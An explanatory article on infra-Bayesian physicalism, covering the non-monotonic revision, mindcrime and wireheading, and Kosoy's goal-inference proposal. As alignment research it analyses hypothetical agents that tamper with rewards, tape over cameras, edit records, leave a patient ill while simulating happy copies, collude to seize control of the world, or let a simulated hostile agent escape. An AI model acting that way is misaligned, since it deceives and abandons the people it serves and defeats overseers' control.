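Kosoy and Appel also ask how much damage the principle would do if it were kept. They imagine a user whose values are a loss function over the histories of a cellular automaton, and an AI that somehow learns this function and turns it into a physicalist loss using the recipe for gliders. They argue that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best the user could hope for.

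The monotonicity principle stops an agent from preferring nothing to something bad, but the agent can still prefer something good to something bad. In most practical choices, the universe computes a complete history whichever option an AI takes, so the AI can rank the options just as the user does. For example, it can prefer a history in which a city is healthy to one in which the same city has a plague.

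Kosoy and Appel identify two kinds of exception. If the AI had to choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, it would choose the worse future. They reply that if those are the only options left, something must already have gone terribly wrong. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good by the user's standards and some bad, and count only the best. They see no incentive for it to do this in most cases.

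They describe one case where the incentive does exist. Suppose the AI serves two users, Alice and Bob, whose values are opposed. It could build one shared world that each of them gives a loss of 0.3. Or it could build one world for each user. Alice gives her own world a loss of 0.1 and Bob's a loss of 0.9, and Bob does the reverse. Because only the best world counts, the AI calculates that separate worlds leave each user with a loss of 0.1, and it builds them. But Bob's world may be full of things that Alice considers atrocities. If both users care equally about what happens in each world, each has an average loss of 0.5 and would have preferred the shared world.

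This exception is serious because an AI with many users will constantly face conflicts between them. The argument about incentives also has a gap, because an AI with no reason to create bad worlds could still create them as a by-product of something else it is doing. Suppose it tests medical treatments by simulating thousands of patients in detail, and many of the simulated patients suffer. Each simulation is a separate computation, so under the 2021 theory none of them can raise the AI's loss, and the AI has no reason to look for a method that causes less suffering. Ogren's expectation that physicalist agents will avoid causing suffering in their own predictions therefore depends on his revision of the theory.

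The principle also interferes with safety methods that set one AI against another. In debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and one wins exactly when the other loses. This requires their loss functions to be L and −L. If neither can rise as more facts become manifest, then L can't change at all, so two monotone agents can't have opposed preferences about which programs run. Kosoy later concluded that such debaters would do best to cooperate, take control of the world, and have it run each of them on an input in which that debater has won.

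Kosoy and Appel thought the problems might be milder for methods in which the AI imitates people instead of learning their loss function. They presented the whole argument as provisional and warned that they could easily have overlooked some failures.

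## Removing the monotonicity principle

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a version of the theory in which agents can want a program not to run. Ogren credits all of the mathematics to Kosoy, who had first sketched it in a short note. The loss function still takes pairs (y, α) as input, but the revision changes which beliefs about those pairs an agent can hold.

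### Beliefs that allow a program not to run

In 2021, an agent's beliefs about (y, α) always came from the liberal bridge transform, which never rules out extra manifest facts. Ogren starts by defining which beliefs are acceptable, wherever they come from. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution Θ over pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions:

- **Consistency.** Θ puts weight only on pairs in which y belongs to α.
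- **No knowledge without computation.** Take any function s from Γ to Γ. In every pair, replace y by s(y) and leave α as it is, then delete the weight on pairs where s(y) is not in α. The result must also belong to Θ.

Suppose Γ has three members, in which 7 × 9 is 63, 42 or 16. The first condition excludes a pair in which the true product is 16 but physics allows only 63 and 42. The second condition is the swapping condition from the liberal transform, with the physical state removed. If the agent thinks the product could be 63 while physics leaves all three answers open, it must also think the product could be 42 or 16 with all three still open. It can be certain of 63 only if α is {63}, meaning something in the universe computes the product.

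Every belief that a 2021 agent could hold still satisfies both conditions, but neither condition forces the agent to allow for extra manifest facts. For example, for a single program that outputs 0 or 1, the set of all contributions on the pairs (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}) satisfies both. An agent with this belief is sure that the program isn't running and has no idea what it would output. No 2021 agent could have this belief, because the liberal transform would add the pairs (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), in which the program runs.

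Ogren also proves that intersections and mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses. The result about mixtures matters because the agent averages over theories of physics with different state spaces. Ogren calls these properties weak evidence that the definition is natural, which seems right, since a poor definition could have them too.

### The conservative bridge transform

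The agent still has to turn a theory of physics into a belief about (y, α). The conservative bridge transform does this in four steps, starting from the liberal transform of the agent's joint belief about computations and physics.

1. Keep only the maximal contributions, which are roughly those with the fewest manifest facts. One contribution ranks above another if it matches all of the other's weight, with the same y, the same physical state and the same or a larger α. It may also have extra weight. A contribution is maximal if no other ranks above it.
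2. Apply every function s to each maximal contribution, deleting weight where s(y) falls outside α, and collect the results.
3. Take the closed convex hull, which adds all mixtures and the boundary.
4. Take the downward closure, which adds every contribution that gives no triple more weight than some member does.

For the unplugged calculator with possible answers 63 and 42, the maximal contributions put a total weight of one on triples where α is {63, 42}. The later steps never shrink α, so the agent concludes that nothing is running the multiplication. The fourth step lowers weights but doesn't change α, so it doesn't restore monotonicity.

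In 2021, Kosoy and Appel rejected the simple repair of taking the maximal contributions and their mixtures. The new transform mainly adds a second step, which makes the result satisfy the second condition on computationalist hypotheses. Kosoy describes the idea behind the transform as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

Ogren proves three results about it:

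- **Proposition 2.** If we discard the physical state from the output, what remains is always a computationalist hypothesis.
- **Proposition 3.** If we apply the transform to a computationalist hypothesis, treating α as the physical state, we get the same hypothesis back.
- **Corollary 1.** Every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some joint belief about computations and physics.

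Proposition 3 is a check that the transform handles manifest facts correctly, since a list of those facts should already contain all the information about which programs are running. The corollary removes the monotonicity principle, because some computationalist hypotheses imply that a given program is not running.

### The lamp again

In the earlier example, a lamp is green with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0 and 0.3 if it outputs 1. Suppose an agent's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Under the liberal transform, the agent's score was 1 however the lamp was wired.

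We expect the new score to be 0.6. Suppose the output is 0 throughout and the contribution's total weight is one, so green has weight 0.9 and red has 0.1. The liberal transform allows at most 0.3 of the green weight and 0.1 of the red weight to have α = {0, 1}. In a maximal contribution, both amounts must reach these limits, so the program runs in the remaining 0.6. If the output is 1 throughout, the program also runs with weight 0.6, but with a red lamp. The weight is 0.6 for every maximal contribution with a total weight of one. This equals the total variation distance between the two rows of the table. It also equals one minus 0.4, the upper probability that the program is unrealised.

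But Ogren's definition also keeps maximal contributions whose total is less than one, and some of these give a higher loss. The worst is:

| Output | Lamp | α | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | {0} | 54/70 |
| 1 | Green | {0, 1} | 3/70 |
| 1 | Red | {0, 1} | 7/70 |

This contribution belongs to the liberal transform. Without any swap, it fits under a mixture that gives output 0 a share of 6/7 and output 1 a share of 1/7. If we send every output to 0, green gets 57/70, or about 0.81, and red gets 0.1, within their limits of 0.9 and 0.1. The other swaps also stay within their limits.

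It is also maximal. We can't add weight to any of the three rows, because they already use up the shares of 6/7 and 1/7. We can't add weight to "output 0, red", because sending every output to 0 would then put more than 0.1 on red. We also can't enlarge α in the first row. Swapping 0 and 1 moves the red weight of 0.1 to output 0, which is allowed only if output 0 has the entire share. If any of the first row's weight had α = {0, 1}, the same swap would move it to output 1, where no share is left.

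The program runs with weight 54/70 in this contribution, and no other maximal contribution gives it more. The agent's score is therefore about 0.77 instead of 0.6.

| How the lamp depends on the program | 2021 score | 2025 score, full-weight contributions only | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly | 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Completely | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The revision still gives the agent a reason to cut the wire between the program and the lamp, since doing so lowers its score from 0.77 to 0. But the intermediate figure no longer has a simple interpretation as a distance between two distributions.

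The score exceeds 0.6 because of the swap that exchanges the two outputs. If the liberal transform tested only the unswapped contribution and the swaps that send every output to a single value, the score would be exactly 0.6. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* already objected that using every function s looks unnatural, and this example supports the objection. Keeping only full-weight contributions in the first step would also give 0.6, but Ogren's proof of Proposition 3 relies on the lighter ones. Ogren suggests looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform can satisfy, which might show whether another definition is better.

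### More information, more loss

If one hypothesis is more informative than another, meaning that its set of contributions is smaller, the liberal transform gives it a more informative result. Ogren shows with a very small example that the conservative transform lacks this useful property.

Let Γ contain two members, 1 and 2, and let there be only one possible physical state. Under the first hypothesis, the agent is totally uncertain whether 1 or 2 is correct. Under the second, it is certain that 1 is correct. The second hypothesis is more informative, but the two results don't fit together:

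| Hypothesis | α under the liberal transform | α under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Totally uncertain | {1}, {2} or {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Certain of 1 | {1} | {1} |

An agent that wants the program not to run assigns an expected loss of 0 to the first hypothesis and 1 to the second. Its expected loss rises because it gained information, even though the physical state is the same. The liberal transform avoids this increase by using the worst case from the start, so both hypotheses have an expected loss of 1.

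Ogren describes the liberal result for the uncertain agent as allowing every combination of computations and physics. The conservative result excludes any connection between them, so the conservative transform takes an agent that doesn't know whether there is a connection and makes it confident that there isn't one. The same problem arises in the example of the sealed metal box with a hidden chip when the agent moves to a more detailed model of physics.

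Kosoy and Appel rejected the simple repair because the agent's score would no longer be an upper bound on its loss, and they expected this to harm learning.

An agent can recover part of the protection by listing the possibilities it is worried about. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that the box is empty and 0.01 to the hypothesis that a chip inside is running the unwanted program. Its score is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If it opens the box and finds the chip, the score rises to 1, as can happen to any agent that takes a small risk. Similarly, the agent can treat suffering below the level of quantum fields as an unlikely hypothesis instead of a possibility that outweighs everything else, which seems closer to how a sensible person would reason. However, the agent is unprotected against possibilities that its prior omits.

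Ogren proves no learning results in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, so the paper doesn't answer the warning about learning. Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a real asymmetry in learning: an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. If so, the asymmetry no longer restricts what the agent can want, but it limits what anyone can prove about the agent's success. A theorem could guarantee that an agent will find out that a valuable program is running, but presumably not that an agent trying to prevent a program will find out that it has succeeded.

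Kosoy's notes on learning sketch a criterion for a physicalist agent whose hypotheses meet conditions like Ogren's. Because of traps, the criterion does not require the agent to learn which physical hypothesis is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates a trap with two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the lowest possible loss forever and any other first move leads to the highest. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy does well in both, and the agent learns which one it is in only after its first move has fixed its loss.

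The agent in Kosoy's sketch instead learns facts about mathematics and uses them to plan under a fixed prior over physics. Its simulator runs computations, its learner chooses which ones to run and eventually writes a program, and its controller uses that program to act in the world. The learner's regret should vanish as its computing time grows.

This avoids part of the 2021 warning, because the agent never has to discover the correct physics. The rest still applies, because a program's output is the kind of information that causes the jump in Ogren's example. One could reply that the jump is correct when the agent learns the output by running the program, since the agent has then made the program run. But Kosoy's notes define successful learning without proving that any agent achieves it.

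### Programs worth preventing

The new theory can represent a preference that Filan raised on AXRP, that a universe is better without a program whose subject wishes they didn't exist. The programmer assigns a higher loss to a universe that runs the program, and the agent uses that loss instead of replacing it with L_max.

The agent that enjoys red rooms and hates green ones also behaves sensibly when the builder offers both rooms or neither. If none of its hypotheses already places it in a green room, it assigns a loss of 0.5 to getting neither room and 0.6 to getting both, as its programmer specified. It therefore chooses neither, whereas the 2021 agent chose both.

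Selfish agents gain the most freedom. Under the 2021 recipe, the best-off copy determined the loss. The programmer can now choose how to weigh the copies, as in this example, where one copy has a life with a loss of 0.1 and another has a life with a loss of 0.7:

| Copies that exist | Best-off copy | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
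| Both | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The total starts at 1 and adds each life's loss minus 0.5, so a life with a loss of 0.5 is neutral. The average has no natural value when there are no copies, so the programmer has to choose one, which here is also 0.5. Under either rule, the agent would rather not exist than have only the second life. It could also accept being switched off if it expected its remaining time to be bad enough.

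The choice between rules raises familiar problems in ethics. An agent that cares about the average will try to prevent a copy with a fairly good life, say with a loss of 0.3, if it already has one with a loss of 0.1. An agent that cares about the total will accept any number of barely worthwhile copies. The theory no longer determines which rule to use, so the programmer has to choose one. Exact duplicates still count once under all three rules, because they make no additional facts manifest.

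Removing the principle also helps an AI with several users. In the Alice and Bob case, a loss function can now average over the two separate worlds instead of counting only the better one for each user. It would give the separate worlds a loss of 0.5 and the shared world a loss of 0.3, so the AI would build the shared one. Designers can also give two debating AIs opposite loss functions, L and −L, without either function reducing to a constant.

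However, the monotonicity principle protected agents from one kind of threat. If someone threatened to run a thousand slightly different miserable copies of a 2021 agent, the agent had no reason to give in, because extra copies could never raise its loss. An agent that cares about the total would count each copy with a loss of 0.7 as adding 0.2, so a thousand copies would raise its loss by 200. It might avoid such threats by being predictably unwilling to give in, but unlike the 2021 agent, it would need a good decision theory to do so.

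### Minds inside predictions

Ogren claims that the theory handles mindcrime, or harm to minds inside a simulation, by default. If running a certain mind would incur a large loss, the agent should use only heuristics that narrow down what the person would do without determining their exact response.

This argument needs the 2025 version of the theory, because no simulation could raise a 2021 agent's loss. Even then, "by default" means only that the programmer doesn't have to write a separate rule for minds inside the AI. The programmer still has to identify the programs that would suffer and give them a high enough loss.

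An agent looking for predictions that take little compute would also find gaps in a carelessly written loss function. Under the all-or-nothing test for whether a program counts, an AI could compute all but the last digit of a suffering person's output without any penalty, although the simulated person would presumably suffer just as much. Programmers who penalise partial results to close this gap have to distinguish harmless rough predictions from harmful simulations.

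Another gap comes from counting exact duplicates only once. If someone has already lived through a terrible illness, the AI could simulate that experience exactly, any number of times, at no extra loss. Anyone who thinks the simulated person suffers again will conclude that the theory permits mindcrime.

Others deny that simulated minds can suffer. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, argues that symbolic computation isn't an intrinsic physical process, because someone who already has experiences must first divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. On this view, a computer can simulate consciousness without producing it. If this is right, an AI that avoids detailed simulations to protect the simulated people loses useful predictions without preventing any suffering.

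The bridge transform provides a partial answer, because it determines whether a computation is running without depending on how an interpreter labels the physical states. But a running computation doesn't show that anyone has an experience. An AI can use the transform to determine whether it is running a program that models a person in pain, but not whether that program feels pain.

Ogren acknowledges that an agent that fears mindcrime may avoid running the computations it needs to learn from. Suppose it doesn't know whether a program contains a suffering mind, and the only way to find out is to run it. Running the program can't be undone, because α covers the whole history of the universe and a fact that is manifest at any time stays manifest. The experiment may therefore be a trap, and an agent that guards against the worst case may never perform it.

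Ogren suggests making the agent slightly more willing to risk mindcrime, for example by having it ignore any mindcrime on a single trusted computer. Kosoy's learning criterion similarly disregards the side effects of computations on the simulator, including any direct contribution they make to the loss, because accounting for side effects is usually incompatible with the unlimited experiments that learning requires.

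This is a large concession, because an AI would do much of its predicting on such a computer. While it was learning, the AI could simulate thousands of suffering patients there, and the learning criterion would not count their suffering against it. Designers could limit which programs the trusted computer runs, or penalise the most detailed simulations of people, but each restriction would rule out experiments that the AI might need. Ogren argues that the theory would still be useful for defining mindcrime precisely even if this conflict turns out to be serious. The 2025 results support that claim better than the stronger claim that the theory handles mindcrime by default.

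## Whether computational goals prevent wireheading

An agent that values certain computations will look for easy ways to run them, and some of these look a lot like cheating. AI researchers call a similar kind of cheating wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected their food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. An agent wireheads when it gets a good reward signal or reading without achieving what its designers wanted the signal to track.

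Suppose a robot looks after Alice, who is ill, and its operators press a button to reward it when she improves. It could fail her in four ways:

- It seizes the reward channel by jamming the button down.
- It deceives its own sensors by taping a photograph of a smiling Alice over its camera.
- It alters its stored goal so that everything counts as success.
- It simulates a healthy Alice on a computer and leaves the real one ill.

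*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses "wireheading" to mean subverting reward or evidence, and leaves self-modifying agents to a companion paper. Running a simulation of Alice doesn't press the reward button, so an agent that only seeks reward has no incentive to run one, but an agent that values computations may.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models tampering with rewards and sensors by placing an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box applies this program to whatever the environment sends, and the agent observes only the result.

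Consider an agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Setting the box to report a reward of 1 gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving the box alone gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. Using the box therefore gives the higher expected reward once P > 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time P passes two thirds, and if r̄ is 0.9, by the time P passes about 0.91.

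Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent pursuing a goal and an agent trying to predict its observations would both use the box. The goal-seeking agent would use it to sooner produce the observations that meet its goal, and the predicting agent would use it to make its observations predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns little from observations it has programmed itself.

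They call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" and offer few strict proofs. The results also assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists. They rely mostly on a second assumption, that the agent's utility depends on what it observes, regardless of what causes the observations.

They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it can gain more only by using the box for longer.

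### Goals about a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the model's states. In one example, the environment has three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables normally follow a fixed pattern, but each step has a 1 per cent chance of a disruption, so the agent has to keep watching. The agent can also overwrite its readings of the two visible variables with any values. Doing so would make it lose track of the hidden variable and guess less well, so it does not overwrite them.

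In a second example, the agent predicts a variable it can see, which takes a new random value every four steps. It averages 0.875 points per step if it watches the variable and 0.5 if it blinds itself. In both examples, the agent's history includes its actions, so it knows when it has faked a reading and doesn't treat that reading as evidence.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the point for a broad class of agents. If the world is deterministic and the agent has learned its rules, the agent gains nothing from further observations, so it no longer has that reason to avoid deceiving itself. The designer also has to describe the valued thing before the agent has learned its model, and hope that the description matches something in that model. A poor model also causes simpler failures. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives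 the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

### Rewriting the goal

Hibbard also proves that an agent won't change its own utility function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment can't read or write its program, and it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The proof works because the agent judges any change by its current utility function. If the robot rewrote its goal to count everything as success, it would stop treating Alice, which is bad by its current goal.

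In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs, and look for designs that give an agent no reason to do either. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe their remedy for reward-function tampering, current-RF optimization. The agent plans with its current reward function, even when it considers futures in which that function has changed. This requires the agent to have access to its reward function, and it removes only the agent's motive for tampering, so a hacker or a hardware fault can still change the code.

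A physicalist agent has the same reason to keep its goal, because it uses its current loss function to score every policy, including policies that would overwrite that function. Computational goals therefore add little protection against overwriting. A stable goal also doesn't prevent wireheading if the goal is about observations. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful, would still use the delusion box.

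### A photograph over the camera

Now suppose the robot is a physicalist agent. Its loss is 0 if the universe runs a detailed program for Alice's recovery and 1 otherwise. Two drugs are equally likely to be the right one, and the camera shows a rash that reveals which one she needs. The right drug works with probability 0.8, and the wrong one never works.

| What the robot does | Loss if it wants to see a smile | Loss if it wants Alice's recovery |
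|---|---|---|
| Watches and gives the right drug | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Covers the camera and guesses | 0 | 0.6 |

Kosoy and Appel don't work through a case like this, but the last column follows from their definitions:

1. The robot scores each policy in advance, using only the pairs (y, α) in which its code follows that policy.
2. The photograph changes what the robot sees, so the universe runs the robot's code on a history that ends with a smile instead of a rash. The loss doesn't depend on how the robot's code responds to either history.
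3. Nothing about the photograph depends on how Alice's body would respond to a drug. Taping it up therefore doesn't make her recovery program run.
4. The photograph can affect the loss only through the robot's next choice. The robot's history includes covering the lens, so the smile tells it nothing about Alice, and it has to guess.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants gliders, because a drawing of a glider in front of its camera doesn't run the programs that compute how the grid changes. Jamming the reward button doesn't help either agent, because this only changes what the agent observes.

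A sufficiently good fake is an exception. Showing a long and correct film of the Game of Life requires computing what happens to each cell, so the universe has run the programs.

A more important exception is the selfish agent, whose loss depends on its own observations. If it has a clear boundary with its environment and nobody simulates it, its physicalist and Cartesian losses match. A physicalist version of Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent should therefore use the delusion box, as the original does. The robot leaves its camera alone because it values programs other than its own, and physicalism alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will value other programs.

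### Bad memories, bad computers and bad lessons

The argument about the photograph assumes that the robot correctly remembers covering the lens. In a later paper on memory, Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. Kosoy and Appel's fair counterfactuals, under which an agent is responsible only for what it does after real memories, partly protect against this. If someone changes only the robot's latest observation, the altered history still passes their tests, so the effect is the same as that of a false camera image. If someone changes an earlier observation, the history usually fails, because the universe never ran the robot's code on the false intermediate steps. The robot then assumes the worst about what it will do next, whatever policy it chooses. This gives it a reason to protect its memory, but no way to act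 well after its memory has been altered like this.

The robot also has to trust the computer on which it runs experiments. If a faulty computer reports that a harmful drug is safe, the right goal won't protect Alice. Running a program can also be dangerous in itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that an AI that is certain its computations have no side effects might simulate a hostile agent, which could then escape the simulation.

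The last gap is that the goal itself may be wrong, because programmers specified it badly or the agent learned it wrongly. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out from its rewards what people want. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and according to the paper "no observation can refute that". If it concludes this, it has a reason to take control of its reward.

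This argument assumes, among other things, that the agent does not start with a strong bias towards the intended reading and that it has enough possible actions to interfere. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* also lists the assumption that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game. Cohen and colleagues discuss remedies such as imitation learning and inferring goals from behaviour, but have concerns about these as well.

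The same ambiguity would affect a physicalist agent that learned its loss function from ratings. One candidate loss depends on the program for Alice's recovery, and another depends on the program that computes the operators' rating. If the operators have always rated honestly, both losses fit every past case. An agent that learns the second loss still has a computational goal, and it can achieve that goal by running the rating program on made-up inputs.

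### Simulated diamonds and blissful copies

An agent with the right goal might still achieve it by simulation. Kosoy and Appel's recipe for diamonds does not distinguish a lump of carbon from a computer that runs the right programs, so a diamond maximiser will use whichever takes fewer resources.

A program could simulate a perfect diamond by computing one small region and working out the rest from it, because the crystal repeats the same small pattern. The flaw that lets one computed glider count many times would also apply to diamonds. Without this shortcut, real carbon seems more efficient than a simulation, since a gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms and storing one byte per atom would take about 50 billion terabytes of memory.

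A selfish agent may be able to wirehead with only one simulation of itself. Under the 2021 rule, its best-off copy determines its loss, so it can run its own code on a computer and feed that copy perfect observations. If the agent's life outside the simulation has a loss of 0.7 and the simulated life has a loss of 0, its total loss is 0, and nothing that happens outside can raise it. Kosoy and Appel don't say that an agent could do this, but their definition seems to allow it.

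Fair counterfactuals block only the version of this plan that takes the least computation. The agent can't start a copy at the end of a wonderful life it never lived, because the universe must have run the agent's code on every earlier step. But it can give the copy the agent's real past and simulate only the future. If 900 steps of a 1,000-step life are over, it has to run the copy for the remaining 100. The simulation can also run very slowly, because the loss function doesn't depend on when each step is computed.

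The 2025 version of the theory permits other rules for combining copies, but changing the rule may not be enough to prevent wireheading. If the agent averages the losses of its two copies, the simulation still lowers its loss from 0.7 to 0.35. The agent gains nothing from the simulation if its worst-off copy determines the loss.

### Leaving Alice ill

The simulation is more troubling when the robot is supposed to be helping someone else. Suppose Alice's life has a loss of 0.1 if she recovers and 0.7 if she stays ill. Treatment works with probability 0.8, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. The robot could instead leave her ill and simulate happy versions of her, each with a loss of 0.1. It would make each simulated life slightly different, because exact duplicates count only once.

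| Life or lives that set the loss | Treat Alice | Simulate one happy life | Simulate five happy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Worst-off | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Of these three rules, the 2021 theory allows only the first, and a robot that follows it abandons Alice. Under the average rule, the robot treats Alice if it could run only one simulation instead, but abandons her if it could run five. Under the worst-off rule, it treats her no matter how many happy lives it could simulate instead. But that rule also gives the robot no reason to create good lives, and a reason to prevent any life that might turn out worse than the worst one so far.

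Naming Alice in the loss function doesn't prevent wireheading, because the simulation runs Alice's own program on different inputs. A more promising approach is to specify more of her life. If she values her friendship with Bob, the loss function can require the universe to run Bob's side of their conversations in full detail. Simulating Alice with a crude imitation of Bob would then not count. The robot would have to simulate Bob as well, along with everyone and everything else that matters to the two of them. Each addition increases the computation the simulation needs, so treating the real Alice may eventually take fewer resources than simulating her. But if the robot has enough computing power to simulate everything the loss function mentions, no further detail of this kind will stop it.

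In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that an AI that sees everything a person sees and pursues that person's utility function would be "an experience machine", satisfying people through false experiences. The phrase comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked and argued that many of us would refuse to plug in. Kosoy also argues that an AI with the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from the person having that experience. Kosoy hopes that a better account of what values are about will address these problems.

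A computational loss can answer part of Nozick's objection, because it can require real friends instead of puppets. It can't answer the objection that life in a complete simulation would still be unreal. On the computationalist stance, such a life lacks nothing, so producing one is one way to achieve the goal, and calling it wireheading assumes the stance is wrong. Simulated people and diamonds count by design in this theory, so someone who wants a diamond for a ring should reject the stance or choose a loss function that includes the ring and its wearer.

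Abandoning Alice is different, because someone can believe that simulated people matter as much as anyone else and still think that a happy simulation doesn't make up for her illness. The problem is how the loss function combines lives, and programmers can fix that without giving up the claim that value belongs to computations.

### What hidden states do as well

Cartesian agents can also have goals about things they don't observe, as Hibbard's agents and agents with hidden rewards do. Either kind could refuse to cover its camera for the same reason as the physicalist robot. Avoiding sensory reward is therefore not a benefit unique to computational goals.

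Computational goals seem to close one loophole in hidden rewards, where each hypothesis supplies its own map from its detailed states to the programmer's model. Suppose the model contains the number of people with malaria. An accurate map has to pick out infected people from a physical description of a whole country. A much shorter map takes the number from the health ministry's database. If the database changes only in ways that the programmer's model allows, both maps can fit the agent's observations, and a prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to the shorter map. An agent that gives the shorter map much weight has a reason to edit the database.

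A physicalist hypothesis can't determine such a map, because the loss function specifies which programs matter. A hypothesis could still link the database to the programs that simulate patients, but it would have a lower prior weight because it would have to describe those programs. This protection depends on the programmer choosing the right programs. If the loss function referred to the database's calculations, the agent would have the same reason to edit the database.

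A loss defined on hidden states has the advantage that it can distinguish a diamond from a complete simulation of one, which a loss on (y, α) can't do. A Cartesian programmer can use a model in which a diamond is a physical object and a simulated diamond is only a pattern of charges in a computer. If the agent's map preserves this difference, simulating diamonds gains the agent nothing. Someone choosing between the two approaches has to decide whether they are more worried about an agent that edits the database or one that moves its patients into a computer.

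## Reading a person's values off a computation

A programmer has to write every loss function discussed so far. They must choose the programs that count as Alice's recovery, or the theory of physics that defines a diamond, and the AI will pursue the resulting loss function even if they choose wrongly. Kosoy has proposed that the AI instead look for its user among the programs that the universe runs, infer which loss function the user's program pursues, and adopt that function as its own.

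The proposal has had three names. In 2022 Kosoy called it PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI finds the agents that could have prevented it from existing, picks out the humans among them, and helps those humans. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) calls it Physicalist Superimitation and drops most of the classification. The AI instead identifies one user by how closely the AI and the user affect each other, and discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals better than that agent does. The proposal became computational superimitation (COSI), its current name, when infra-Bayesian physicalism was renamed "formal computational realism", but Kosoy's outline of the steps stayed the same. The bigger change in those years was the removal of the monotonicity principle, which would have prevented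 the AI from sharing a user's wish that some program not run.

All three versions are informal. They describe which policy would be best, and leave open how a real computer could find a good one.

### How well a program pursues a goal

To infer goals, the AI needs a measure of how good a program is at achieving a given goal. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) defines one, called physicalist intelligence and written g. Let G be a program, G* the policy it actually carries out, and ξ a probability distribution over policies that serves as a baseline. For a loss function L and a prior ζ:

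g = −log₂ Pr_{π∼ξ} [L_pol(π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(G*, ζ)]

The probability is the share of randomly drawn policies that do at least as well as the program's own. If half of them do, g is 1 bit. If 1 in 1,024 does, g is 10 bits.

An agent with few choices can't have a high g. The earlier agent, which acts three times with two possible actions and two possible observations, has about two million policies. But under fair counterfactuals, a policy's loss depends only on its actions after the seven histories it could itself produce. A uniformly random policy matches the agent's policy on all seven with probability 1 in 128, so g is at most 7 bits however well the agent does.

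An agent's g would be infinite only if the baseline gave no weight to any policy that does as well as the agent's, including the agent's own. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline. This gives some weight to every policy that a program can carry out, so an agent's g can be very high but not infinite.

### Trading success against simplicity

Any program is excellent at something. If L assigns 0 to the exact behaviour of a particular table and 1 to everything else, the table achieves it perfectly. The AI therefore has to penalise loss functions that are complicated to describe. A summary of a talk by Kosoy, titled *PreDCA*, gives the rule as a probability, which in terms of loss is:

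Pr[L] ∝ 2^(g − K(L))

K(L) is the Kolmogorov complexity of L, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. (The summary's prose describes g as counting random policies that do worse than the agent's. Its formula, like Kosoy and Appel's, counts those that do at least as well.)

Suppose Alice usually looks after her health but sometimes smokes after dinner. Under one candidate loss function, she wants to be healthy, and under another, she wants to be healthy except after dinner, when she wants a cigarette.

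| Candidate | Random policies that do as well | g | K(L) | g − K(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Health, except after dinner | 1 in 4,096 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The rival fits her behaviour better, but it takes six more bits to describe and gains only two bits of g. The AI therefore prefers the simple candidate by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, and treats the cigarettes as mistakes.

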